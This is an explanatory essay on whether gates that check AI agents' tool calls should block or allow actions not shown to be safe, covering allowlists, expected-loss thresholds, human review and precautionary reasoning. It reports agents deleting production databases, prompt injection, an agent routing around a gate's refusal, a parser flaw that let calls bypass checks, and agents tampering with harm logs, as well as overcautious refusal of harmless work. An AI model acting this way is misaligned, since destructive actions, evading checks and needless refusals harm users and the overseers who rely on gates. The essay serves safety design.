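# Blocking AI actions that have not been shown to be safe: the case for and against default-deny

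## What does it mean to deny an action by default?

A default-deny policy blocks every action unless someone has shown it to be safe, while a permissive default allows every action unless someone has shown it to be dangerous. Computer engineers have weighed the two since the 1960s, first for files on shared machines and later for network traffic and the programs that may run on an office laptop. The same choice now comes up for AI agents, which can delete files, spend money and send email with nobody watching each step.

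An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions that fetch information (for example, read an email) or change something (for example, make a bank transfer). A control program gives the model its task and the history so far, the model replies with the next tool call, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, list failures that have occurred in practice, including agents emptying users' inboxes, deleting production databases and attacking outside infrastructure. Sometimes an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Failures also happen without an attacker, as when a browsing agent got a "not found" result, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

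The usual defence is a gate, a component between the model and its tools that receives each proposed action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a typical gate, which checks the tool's name, the arguments, the destination and the requester's role against rules the operator wrote, such as a limit of 100 results on any search of company filings.

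### Three findings

The evidence about a proposed action can show that it is safe, show that it is dangerous, or settle neither, in which case the action is undetermined. Default-deny and a permissive default both run actions shown to be safe and block actions shown to be dangerous. They differ only on undetermined actions, which default-deny blocks and a permissive default runs.

The standards body OASIS built this distinction into XACML 3.0, a language for access-control policies. A decision in XACML is Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy covers the request) or Indeterminate (the checker could not reach a decision, for example because the network failed or information was missing). A "deny-biased" enforcement point allows a request only if the decision is Permit, while a "permit-biased" one refuses a request only if the decision is Deny. Apart from extra conditions that can be attached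 to a decision, the two differ only in how they handle NotApplicable and Indeterminate.

A system can have a different default for each of those two values. In Oathpost, the gate that Shaw built and tested, an operator can give a role a closed list of tools, which is default-deny. But when the gate can't reach a decision, the factory setting lets the call proceed and raises an alert. Shaw found that one of the gate's four front ends could not process integers of 2<sup>53</sup> or more. The operator's policy was correct, and a search for 10<sup>30</sup> results should have failed the limit of 100. However, the front end never checked the call against the rules, so the factory setting let it through and only a counter went up.

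Designers also choose which cases count as undetermined. The gate in *Bounded Loops* (2026) can return PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY, but it may return INCAPACITY only if the request is malformed or a reference file is missing or unreadable. An agent that submits an empty file gets a REJECT, because the design treats "there was nothing to check" as an answer. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) instead restricts approval, allowing a positive result only if there are no confirmed violations and no required facts are still unknown.

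A gate may pass undetermined actions to a person. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) uses the word "graylist" for items not yet established as benign or malicious, and mentions prompting the user or notifying an administrator as ways to handle them. The gate still needs a default until somebody answers.

### Ten actions on a shared drive

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its shared drive, and the gate has five rules. Three rules allow the agent to list files on the drive, create folders there, and move a file to a folder that has no file of the same name. The other two forbid it from deleting anything from the legal folder or sending files outside the company. The agent then proposes ten actions.

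| Proposed action | Rule | Default-deny | Permissive default | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files on the drive | permits | allow | allow | harmless |
| Create a folder for 2025 invoices | permits | allow | allow | harmless |
| Move an invoice into that folder | permits | allow | allow | harmless |
| Delete an old contract from the legal folder | forbids | block | block | harmful |
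| Email the payroll sheet to an outside address | forbids | block | block | harmful |
| Delete a temporary file | none | block | allow | harmless |
| Compress last year's photos | none | block | allow | harmless |
| Post "finished" in the team channel | none | block | allow | harmless |
| Switch off the nightly backup to free space | none | block | allow | harmful |
| Run a clean-up script from an old folder | none | block | allow | harmful |

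The two policies give the same result wherever a rule applies and differ on the five actions that no rule mentions. Default-deny keeps the backup running and prevents the unknown script from starting, but it also blocks three harmless actions. One of these is deleting a temporary file, which is roughly the tidying the company asked for. The permissive default allows all five actions, so the tidying gets done but the backup stops and the unknown script runs.

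The gate has no access to the last column. Even the temporary file is less obvious than it looks. In an example from *SafeCommit* (2026), an agent has a stored note that a folder is disposable and a directory listing that shows recent files but not whether the path is now a symbolic link (a pointer to another location). The folder may still be temporary and safe to delete, or somebody may have turned it over to shared results. Checking the link and the owner would show which is true. "Undetermined" therefore describes the state of the evidence, which a quick check can sometimes change.

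In the example, the two forbidding rules are redundant under default-deny, since the gate would have blocked those actions anyway, and the three permitting rules are redundant under the permissive default. Most real systems therefore keep one main list, which is an allowlist (or whitelist) under default-deny and a blocklist under the permissive default. Antivirus software is the standard example of a blocklist. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend allowlists of approved programs mainly for high-risk machines and for centrally managed ones whose workload seldom changes.

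### Saltzer's two arguments

E. Glaser suggested denying by default in 1965. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) made it the first of five design principles drawn from Multics, a time-sharing operating system then running at MIT. The principle was to base protection on permission rather than exclusion. A year later, Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave it its lasting name, "fail-safe defaults". The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* includes it among the older security principles that can also apply to agents.

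Saltzer gave two independent arguments. One is that designers of a large system will overlook things ("some objects will be inadequately considered"), and if the default is refusal, whatever they forgot stays blocked. The security engineer Marcus Ranum later supported this argument with numbers in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). A typical antivirus package at the time recognized some 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Listing the 30 programs is less work, and the list does not go out of date each time somebody writes a new virus.

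The counting argument depends on the good things being few and known in advance, which is true of a firewall or an office laptop but much less true of a general-purpose agent. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. Calling it is right when the user has asked for a refund to go out, but it is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, so a fixed list must either permit the theft or block legitimate refunds. They propose generating a new policy for each task instead. Saltzer's version of the argument applies to agents better than Ranum's does. Designers will still overlook actions, probably more of them, and refusal still keeps the overlooked ones from doing damage. But many more of the overlooked actions will be harmless ones that the user wanted.

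The other argument concerns mistakes in the protection mechanism. Saltzer expected people to notice quickly when a mechanism for granting permission is faulty, because it tends to refuse access. A faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which can go unnoticed. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured a modern counterpart in code editing. An agent can tell an editing tool to replace certain line numbers, or it can quote the text it wants to change. After the file had shifted by a single line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that had to match the quoted text exactly either worked or failed in a way the agent could detect.

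A refusal can still do harm when people notice it, though. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for a gate. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool for unauthenticated users, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. Anyone testing that agent would spot the fault at once, much as Saltzer predicted, but a customer using it would be stuck. People may also be slower to notice a refusal when the gate refuses an agent rather than a person. The gate that Tiffany and colleagues built reports a refusal to the agent, so that the agent can correct itself, and not to the user. If the agent then finds another way to do the task, nobody has a reason to complain about the faulty rule.

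Multics did not follow the principle fully. Its access lists let an owner admit everyone on a project except one named person, because naming every other member was too clumsy. Saltzer conceded in a footnote that this broke the rule. Vendors also have a commercial reason to depart from the principle. In the draft of XACML 4.0, OASIS observes that vendors ship computing platforms with the maximum possible privilege to suit the widest range of customers, and leave it to each customer to restrict the platforms.

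### False blocks and missed harms

A gate can err by refusing a safe action, which is a false block, or by allowing a harmful one, which is a missed harm. On the shared drive, default-deny produced three false blocks and no missed harms, while the permissive default produced two missed harms and no false blocks. False blocks mean lost work, and people who meet too many of them start switching the gate off.

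Two terms from program analysis describe the checker, the part of the gate that weighs the evidence. Both are relative to a specification, the precise statement of what counts as safe. A sound checker never approves an action that violates the specification. A complete checker approves every action that satisfies it. If the specification captures safety exactly and the gate runs only what the checker approves, the terms line up with the two errors like this:

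| | Gate allows the action | Gate blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| Action is safe | correct | false block (none if the checker is complete) |
| Action is harmful | missed harm (none if the checker is sound) | correct |

The specification matters a good deal, because if it consists only of "delete nothing from the legal folder", even a perfectly sound checker will approve switching off the backup. Soundness and completeness are also of little use alone, since a checker can be sound by approving nothing or complete by approving everything.

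Xie, Naik and colleagues explain in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* that, for most properties of practical interest, no program can decide every case. A sound checker, which must never allow an unsafe action, therefore has to lean towards refusal and will reject some safe actions. They weigh soundness against computing time and the user's patience. The designers of C and C++ deliberately gave up soundness in their type systems because they were worried about speed and convenience. Java, in the mid-1990s, was the first popular language whose designers meant its static type checking to be sound.

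The word "sound" can also mislead. Smaragdakis (2016) points out that people who analyse programs without running them typically call a tool sound if it catches every bug, while people who analyse running programs call it sound if it warns only of real bugs. Both groups mean that whatever the tool claims is true, but they have different claims in mind. For a gate, the claim is that the action meets the specification, so a sound checker lets no violation through.

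A test of Althoubi's checker for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to operate a computer, shows how the default affects the errors a checker makes. The checker assesses only whether the computer can run a command as written, not whether running it is wise. In a test with 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and refused 10.0% of the valid ones. Its checks on syntax and on whether the named program exists caught half of the invalid commands and refused no valid ones. All 198 false blocks came from the check on options, which is default-deny: it refuses any option missing from a list extracted from the tool's help text. The false blocks were caused by gaps in that list. For about 9% of tools, the checker could not extract a list, so it allowed all options by default. Also allowing one ambiguous form of option cut the false blocks to 7.0% of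 valid commands without reducing detection. But the test contained no invalid options of that form, so it did not measure how many invalid commands this change would let through.

### What counts as proof

"Shown to be safe" can rest on strong or weak evidence. Often the evidence is only that the action matches a pattern on a list, and its strength depends on the pattern. Sedgewick and colleagues warn against recognising approved programs by filename alone, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. A digital signature combined with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, is far harder to fake. Yu and colleagues compiled a written policy into a gate of matching rules that decides in microseconds. In simulated airline customer service, it cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. Those figures measure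 breaches of the policy's clauses rather than harm.

Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers, text or lists of files. Before a program runs, a type checker verifies that no operation will receive a value of the wrong type. If the type system is sound, a program that passes will not produce a type error on any input. The program may still delete the wrong file, because that file has the same type as the intended one.

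A formal proof can extend the guarantee to what an action does. The proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, that the action satisfies the specification in every situation allowed by a world model, which is the description of the agent's surroundings that the gate uses to predict effects. Yu and colleagues describe a system called VeriGuard that applies this kind of reasoning to the policy's code. Somebody must first write a formal contract stating what has to hold before and after each function runs, and the system then revises the code until a verifier accepts it. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model leaves out symbolic links, a deletion can destroy the shared results despite a valid proof that it touches only temporary files.

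A probability bound limits the chance of harm without ruling it out, and testing can establish one. If 3,000 independent trials produce no harm, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 0.1%, because at that rate 3,000 trials would all be harmless only about one time in twenty (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). The bound applies to new actions only if they arise under the same conditions as the trials. It also limits the chance of harm per action, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could stay within it while causing about one harm a day.

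Some gates rely on another language model's answers. Tiffany and colleagues use a model for narrow yes-or-no questions that ordinary code cannot settle, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model's answer carries no guarantee by itself, but enough measurements of how often it is wrong could support a probability bound.

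## When does uncertainty justify refusing an action?

Whether a gate should run an action depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. A 1% chance of a mistake is fine for a spelling correction but far too high for deleting a company's customer records. The usual way to weigh both is to compare the expected loss from allowing the action with the expected loss from refusing it.

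Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and B the benefit the user forgoes if the gate refuses a safe action. Allowing the action costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. Refusing costs B whenever the action was in fact safe, which is (1 − p)B on average. The gate should therefore allow the action when pL is less than (1 − p)B, or, after rearranging, when

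p < B / (B + L).

Suppose an agent proposes to reword a sentence in a file whose earlier versions the computer keeps. A good edit saves the user $5 of work, and a bad one costs $2 to undo. The gate should allow the edit as long as the chance that it is bad is below 5/7, or about 71%, even if it is more likely to be bad than good.

Suppose the agent is about to delete what looks like an unused copy of a database. Deleting it saves $50 in storage, but if it is the live database that customers depend on, the company loses $500,000. Deletion is worth the risk only if the chance that it is the live database is below 50/500,050, or about 1 in 10,000. An agent that is 99.9% sure it has found an unused copy should still not delete it, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong is about ten times the threshold.

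In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misunderstood a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent made the deletion with a single call to the company's cloud provider, so a gate could have prevented it only by blocking that call.

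The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so nobody has to assign exact values to these outcomes. *OverAct* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent's choice of tools. If a model behaves as though leaving out a needed tool is worse than calling an unnecessary one, its threshold for calling a tool falls, and it calls tools that are only marginally relevant.

The threshold also determines how precisely p must be known. The edit should be allowed at any p up to 71%, so even a very rough estimate is enough. The database action should be allowed only if the evidence rules out every p above 1 in 10,000. When the evidence doesn't show which side of the threshold p is on, default-deny treats it as above and a permissive default treats it as below. Default-deny is therefore the better guess when L is thousands of times larger than B, and usually the worse one when the two are close.

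### Asking a person

A gate can also ask a person whether to allow the action. Let c be the loss from the interruption and r the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the person stops. Asking always incurs c, and also incurs L when the action is harmful and the person misses it, so its expected loss is c + p(1 − r)L. This is lower than the expected loss from allowing the action only if c is less than p × r × L. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *CASEL* for any check a gate could run before an action.

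If an action has a probability p = 0.001 of causing a loss L = 1,000, allowing it without review gives an expected loss of 1. Asking a reviewer adds an interruption, counted as a loss of c = 0.5. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions reduces the expected total to 0.6, of which 0.5 is the interruption and 0.1 is the harm that still gets through. With a reviewer who catches only 14%, the total rises to 1.36, so it would be better not to ask. These rates are close to those in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where an automated classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands and paid testers caught 13.6%.

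Asking also has to beat refusing, which it does when c + p(1 − r)L is less than (1 − p)B. If B is 10 and the reviewer approves every safe action, the two conditions together give these ranges for p:

| Reviewer | Allow | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% | below 0.06% | 0.06% to 8.6% | above 8.6% |
| Catches 14% | below 0.36% | 0.36% to 1.1% | above 1.1% |
| Nobody to ask | below 1.0% | never | above 1.0% |

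A good reviewer is worth consulting on many actions that the gate would otherwise have refused and some that it would have allowed, but a poor one is worth consulting only on close calls. Doctors have used the same scheme since *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cut-off, orders a test between the two, and treats above the upper one.

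The agent's own accuracy also matters. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot choosing a repair, with a penalty of 10 for a wrong repair and 3 for asking a person, who answers correctly 80% of the time. A robot that diagnoses the fault correctly 40% of the time has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the penalty for asking is 10, it should never ask. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model can hand its task to a senior one, and the gain from doing so likewise depends on how much more often the senior model is right.

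An agent could make this comparison itself, but language models differ widely in when they defer to a human. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make a series of predictions, told them how accurate each was likely to be, and let them act on the prediction or hand the decision to a human. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when the likely accuracy was about 53%. Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that the estimated accuracy at which it would hand over half was above 100%.

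If a wrong action carries four times the penalty of asking, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B about this ratio barely helped, raising its share of correct choices from 62.0% to 63.9%. After training to write out the expected penalty, it chose correctly almost every time. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic is evidently easy to teach, but estimating the probability of being right is harder, and an overconfident estimate has the same effect as setting the threshold too low.

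Zhang and colleagues compared rules for deciding which actions to check, using simulated 20-action tasks and the same amount of computing for each rule. When the gate checked the actions most likely to fail, 14.8% of tasks included a seriously harmful action. When it ranked actions by the probability of failure multiplied by the severity of the consequences, that figure fell to 5.8%, but the share of actions sent to a person rose from 6.9% to 12.6%. With CASEL, which also weighs the resources each check uses, 7.0% of tasks included a seriously harmful action and 8.7% of actions were sent to a person. The simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of errors. If reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, the extra approvals would prevent much less harm.

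### A threshold of exactly zero

As L grows relative to B, the threshold B/(B + L) approaches zero. Strict default-deny, which requires evidence that rules out harm entirely, sets the threshold at zero. It would minimise expected loss only if the possible loss were infinite or the action had no value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a rule of this type that the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed in 2003. The rule removes any option that has a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level.

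A gate that allows only actions with exactly zero risk of harm would block everything, because no claim about the real world can be proved with certainty. More harmless trials lower the bound on the harm rate but never bring it to zero, and even three million are consistent with about one harm in a million actions. A formal proof doesn't remove the uncertainty, because only evidence can show that its world model matches the actual computer. Even listing the files on a drive could do harm if somebody has tampered with the listing tool.

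Default-deny gates that people use must tolerate some risk, even if nobody has written down how much. An operator who puts "create a folder" on an allowlist has judged the remaining risk small enough. Reversing the burden of proof in regulation also leaves room for some risk, though critics often assume it means demanding certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whoever proposes an activity must show it to be safe "to a certain threshold".

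Who has to supply the evidence still matters when the threshold is above zero. The encyclopedia cites the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, who argues that companies have a reason to investigate their products if they must show them to be safe, but may avoid investigating if products are presumed safe until proven otherwise. An agent's developer is in a similar position, because better evidence can get more of the agent's actions allowed under default-deny but can only get more of them blocked under a permissive default.

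### Keeping options open

The threshold formula treats allowing and refusing an action as final. Often the gate could also postpone the decision, which can be very valuable if the action is irreversible.

Suppose an agent wants to delete an old dataset. Deletion saves $50 if nobody needs the data and destroys $2,000 of work if somebody does. The probability that somebody needs it is 2%, which is below the threshold of 50/2,050, or 2.4%, so the gate should allow the deletion, for an average gain of $9 (0.98 × $50 − 0.02 × $2,000). But suppose the dataset's owner is back tomorrow and will know whether anyone needs it, and another day of storage costs $1. If the agent waits, it can avoid deleting data that somebody needs, and the average gain rises to $48 (0.98 × $50 − $1).

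If the owner has left the company and nobody else knows, waiting wastes the dollar. Waiting is also the worse choice if the agent can restore the data for $20, because deleting immediately then gains $48.60 on average.

Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. According to an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, the effect requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

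People who defend delay tend to forget that its option value depends on the opportunity to learn. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the option value can never exceed the value of the information, so it is zero when there is nothing to learn. This result applies to all-or-nothing decisions, and some of his conclusions change when partial steps are possible, such as when an agent can delete one folder at a time.

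A gate that refuses an irreversible action should also start an inquiry, such as a message to the owner or a check on where a link points. If it only logs the refusal and nobody reads the log, the user loses the benefit of the action and nobody learns anything. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate for agents that rely on old stored notes. The gate lets an action proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the loss from abstaining and the probability of a large loss is below a set limit. It also weighs what a further check would reveal against the resources it would use.

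Sometimes the information needed to resolve the uncertainty arrives within seconds. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice agents, gives the example of a speaker who says "fifty, sorry, fifteen". An agent that acts on "fifty" has used the wrong number. The paper recommends committing late when an action is irreversible.

The gate can also replace the action with a reversible one. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether models ask at the right moments, includes two scenarios that differ in whether the agent moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Moving the file to the Trash tidies the folder just as well and leaves time to find out whether anyone needs it.

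### The precautionary principle

All these calculations need a value for p. Regulators of chemicals and new technologies often don't have one, and they have argued for decades about what to do in that case. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, which amounts to default-deny for industry.

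The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong version gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, so a rule against risky options ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Sunstein thinks the principle seems usable only because people look at some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and tend to assume that nature is benign.

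Sunstein's objection applies to a gate whenever refusing an action can do harm. If an agent proposes a security update, installing it might crash the server, and skipping it might let an attacker in. A rule against anything that might cause harm would forbid both. Default-deny blocks the update, but only because it ignores the harm that skipping it could do, which is the kind of oversight Sunstein describes.

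Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacked a version of the principle that hardly anyone holds. The philosopher Daniel Steel and the economist Alan Randall point out that most formulations apply only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. With AI agents, these dangers are often unequal. Delaying an email for an hour rarely does as much damage as sending the payroll sheet to a stranger.

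The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made the restriction precise in 2006, starting from a decision rule called maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. For a gate, refusing yields nothing either way, while allowing yields a gain of B or a loss of L. Maximin therefore refuses any action that could do the slightest harm, even if the chance is one in a billion. Gardiner would use the rule only if four conditions hold:

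- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-maker cares relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

Deleting the database in the earlier example can meet all four conditions. Nobody has a reliable figure for p, the company hardly cares about $50, losing the database would be unacceptable, and the PocketOS case shows that it can happen. Rewording a sentence doesn't meet all four because it can't lead to an unacceptable outcome. A gate built on Gardiner's rule would refuse by default when all four conditions hold and compare expected costs in all other cases.

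The requirement that outcomes be realistic answers an objection by the philosopher Neil Manson, discussed in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. If the mere possibility of catastrophe rules out an action, it also rules out the precaution, which could conceivably end in catastrophe too. Hopster notes that other philosophers impose similar limits, one of them called the "anti-paranoia requirement". Somebody still has to decide which disasters are realistic, and for an agent that can take actions nobody foresaw, that may be as hard as estimating p.

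Another philosopher, Greg Bognar, argues that Gardiner's rule is redundant because treating the possible outcomes as equally likely and comparing expected costs gives the same results where the rule applies. Setting p to one half in the threshold formula blocks any action for which L is larger than B, including the database deletion. But it also blocks a status email worth $5 that could at worst cause $50 of confusion, even though Gardiner's rule would not apply to it. Critics of this approach add that assuming equal odds gives an illusion of control, because nobody has any evidence for those odds.

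*There is no core to precaution* argues against looking for a single rule and describes several precautionary practices from navigation. Applied to gates on AI actions, this approach would favour a mix of measures such as delays, limits and extra checks.

Sunstein and Gardiner are closer than their dispute suggests. Sunstein also supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses it to argue for regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he accepts that some probabilities are unknown, possibly including those of harm from AI, but warns that maximin has serious problems even then. Either position could justify refusing an action that could be catastrophic when nobody can say how likely that is, but neither supports refusing every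 action whose safety is unproven.

Whether to relax a block once the probability of harm is known depends on the reason for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates pessimism about unknown probabilities from giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. An operator who blocks deletions only because the probability of harm is unknown should relax the rule when good measurements put it below the threshold. An operator who gives extra weight to disasters would require an even lower probability.

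## How can an agent limit a risk it does not yet understand?

The threshold formula compares the probability of harm with what is at stake, but in a new situation an agent may have no reliable probability to use. Suppose the agent on the shared drive finds an old, undocumented script named "cleanup". It has no record of anybody running the script, and running it to find out what it does would mean taking the risk the agent needs to measure. Most proposals have the agent keep to what is familiar or act as if the worst explanation it can't yet rule out is true, and several also let it ask a person.

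### Keeping to what is familiar

In 2018 alignment researchers discussed whitelisting, a form of default-deny for side effects, which are the changes an agent makes to its surroundings while pursuing some other goal. A robot told to move a box across a room may knock over a vase because nobody mentioned the vase. Its designers could forbid breaking vases, but they could never list everything else it might break. Instead, they show the robot examples of acceptable changes and penalize any kind of change missing from the examples. The robot estimates what each object is, and the penalty grows with the shift in those estimates, for example when a vase becomes a heap of shards. The designers can allow it to turn shards into a vase without allowing the reverse.

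As with any allowlist, leaving out a harmless change only makes the robot miss an opportunity. A harder problem is that the robot detects only changes from one kind of object to another. A strong magnet can wipe a hard drive, but the result is still a hard drive. Most of the harm a software agent can do is like this, since an overwritten database is still a database. Whitelisting also penalises changes no matter who causes them, which gives the robot a reason to stop people from making changes or to lock objects away. Penalising only changes that would not have happened without the robot helps in part, but the penalty would still cover what people do in response to the robot.

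In *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered how an agent should generalise from approved examples. In his example, an unknown category of numbers includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also admits −1 and 9<sup>999</sup>. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits far fewer numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" fewer still. A list of the four approved numbers admits the fewest, but it excludes everything new. Yudkowsky wanted agents to learn reasonably simple rules that admit as little as possible.

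Narrow rules can exclude dangers that nobody thought to mention. If an agent learns to make burritos from five good ones and five objects that aren't burritos, none of the examples shows that botulinum toxin should be left out. Adding a burrito with botulinum to the bad examples still wouldn't rule out ricin or radioactive iodine. A narrow rule that allows only burritos like the five good ones excludes all of these poisons, because none of the five contained any. Similarly, an agent that has seen people approve the deletion of old ".tmp" files from a scratch folder could learn to delete any ".tmp" file, or only old ones in that folder. Only the narrower rule protects a ".tmp" file that somebody is using in the legal folder.

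Yudkowsky also applied the idea to plans. An agent making a burrito, for example, should buy ingredients and cook them, as people do, rather than build it with nanomachines. If an unusual step looks much better than the alternatives, the agent should point it out to the user before taking it. Arbital's entry concedes that a powerful optimiser might still find a dangerous case inside a narrow rule, and that users may check a step and miss the problem. It also gives no way to decide how narrow the rule should be.

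### The worst theory still in play

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) quantify this kind of caution in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the evidence. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

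In practice, theories are not equally plausible, so a gate should be able to ignore the far-fetched ones. Each theory starts with a prior, its weight before any evidence, which the evidence updates to a posterior. The gate ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all likelier ones. It refuses the action if the probability of harm under any of the kept theories exceeds a limit C.

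Suppose the agent has three theories about the clean-up script:

| What the script deletes | Posterior | Posterior as a share of its own and all likelier ones | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files only | 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 | 0.001 |
| Files nobody has opened for a year | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.082 | 0.2 |
| Everything in the folder | 0.02 | 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.02 | 0.9 |

With C = 0.1, the verdict depends on how the gate combines them:

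| Method | Theories used | Estimated probability of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | all three | 0.035 | allow |
| Cautious bound, α = 0.1 | first | 0.001 | allow |
| Cautious bound, α = 0.05 | first two | 0.2 | refuse |
| Cautious bound, α = 0.01 | all three | 0.9 | refuse |

An expected-loss calculation would use the average as p. If the script really empties the folder, the average is about 25 times too low. The cautious bound works more like maximin, and α determines which bad theories are plausible enough to count.

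The paper's Proposition 4.5 states when the bound can be trusted. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious bound is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. If the three theories had equal priors of 1/3, α = 0.01 would give a guarantee of just under 97%, α = 0.05 just under 85%, and α = 0.1 just under 70%. The two settings with the stronger guarantees are the ones that refuse the script.

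The proof relies on a limit to how badly evidence can mislead. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, if the prior is 1/3 and δ is 5%, the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 1/60. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it also exceeds α. This is enough for the gate to keep the true theory, because the combined posterior of all the theories can't exceed 1. The highest probability of harm under any kept theory is then at least as high as the true probability.

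Bengio and colleagues also derived a simpler rule for independent observations, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. For the script, the products are 0.0009, 0.016 and 0.018, so the gate would use the third theory's probability of harm, 0.9. The rule is reliable only after enough observations, and nobody knows in advance how many that is. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it did earlier. Proposition 4.5 requires neither independence nor a minimum amount of data.

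The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. If the script actually emails the files to a stranger and none of the theories includes that possibility, no value of α is small enough to provide the guarantee. Adding more theories makes such a gap less likely but lowers the prior of each one. If the true theory's prior is one in a million, a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.00000005. A gate with such a low α keeps many far-fetched theories, and any one of them can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, because some simple theories that treat harmless actions as harmful can remain consistent with any amount of data.

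The bound can also help when an agent might tamper with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the log records it. While the log works properly, both theories fit the evidence equally well. If somebody tampers with the log, the new evidence favours the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the gate will very probably keep both theories until the first attempt at tampering, so it can refuse that attempt if tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory.

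### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. There were 10 arms, each with 10 visible yes-or-no features. Only some features raised the payout, and the agent had to work out which ones from its rewards. It initially treated all 1,024 possible combinations as equally likely. If a single reward exceeded a fixed level, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the arms that paid best were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each gate.

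When α was close to 1, the gate rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, the agent rarely died but also rarely earned rewards, because the gate blocked almost every arm. Raising the limit C helped little, since the worst remaining theory usually exceeded even the higher limit. The rule for independent observations was similarly strict. With middling values of α, the cautious bound performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the plain average.

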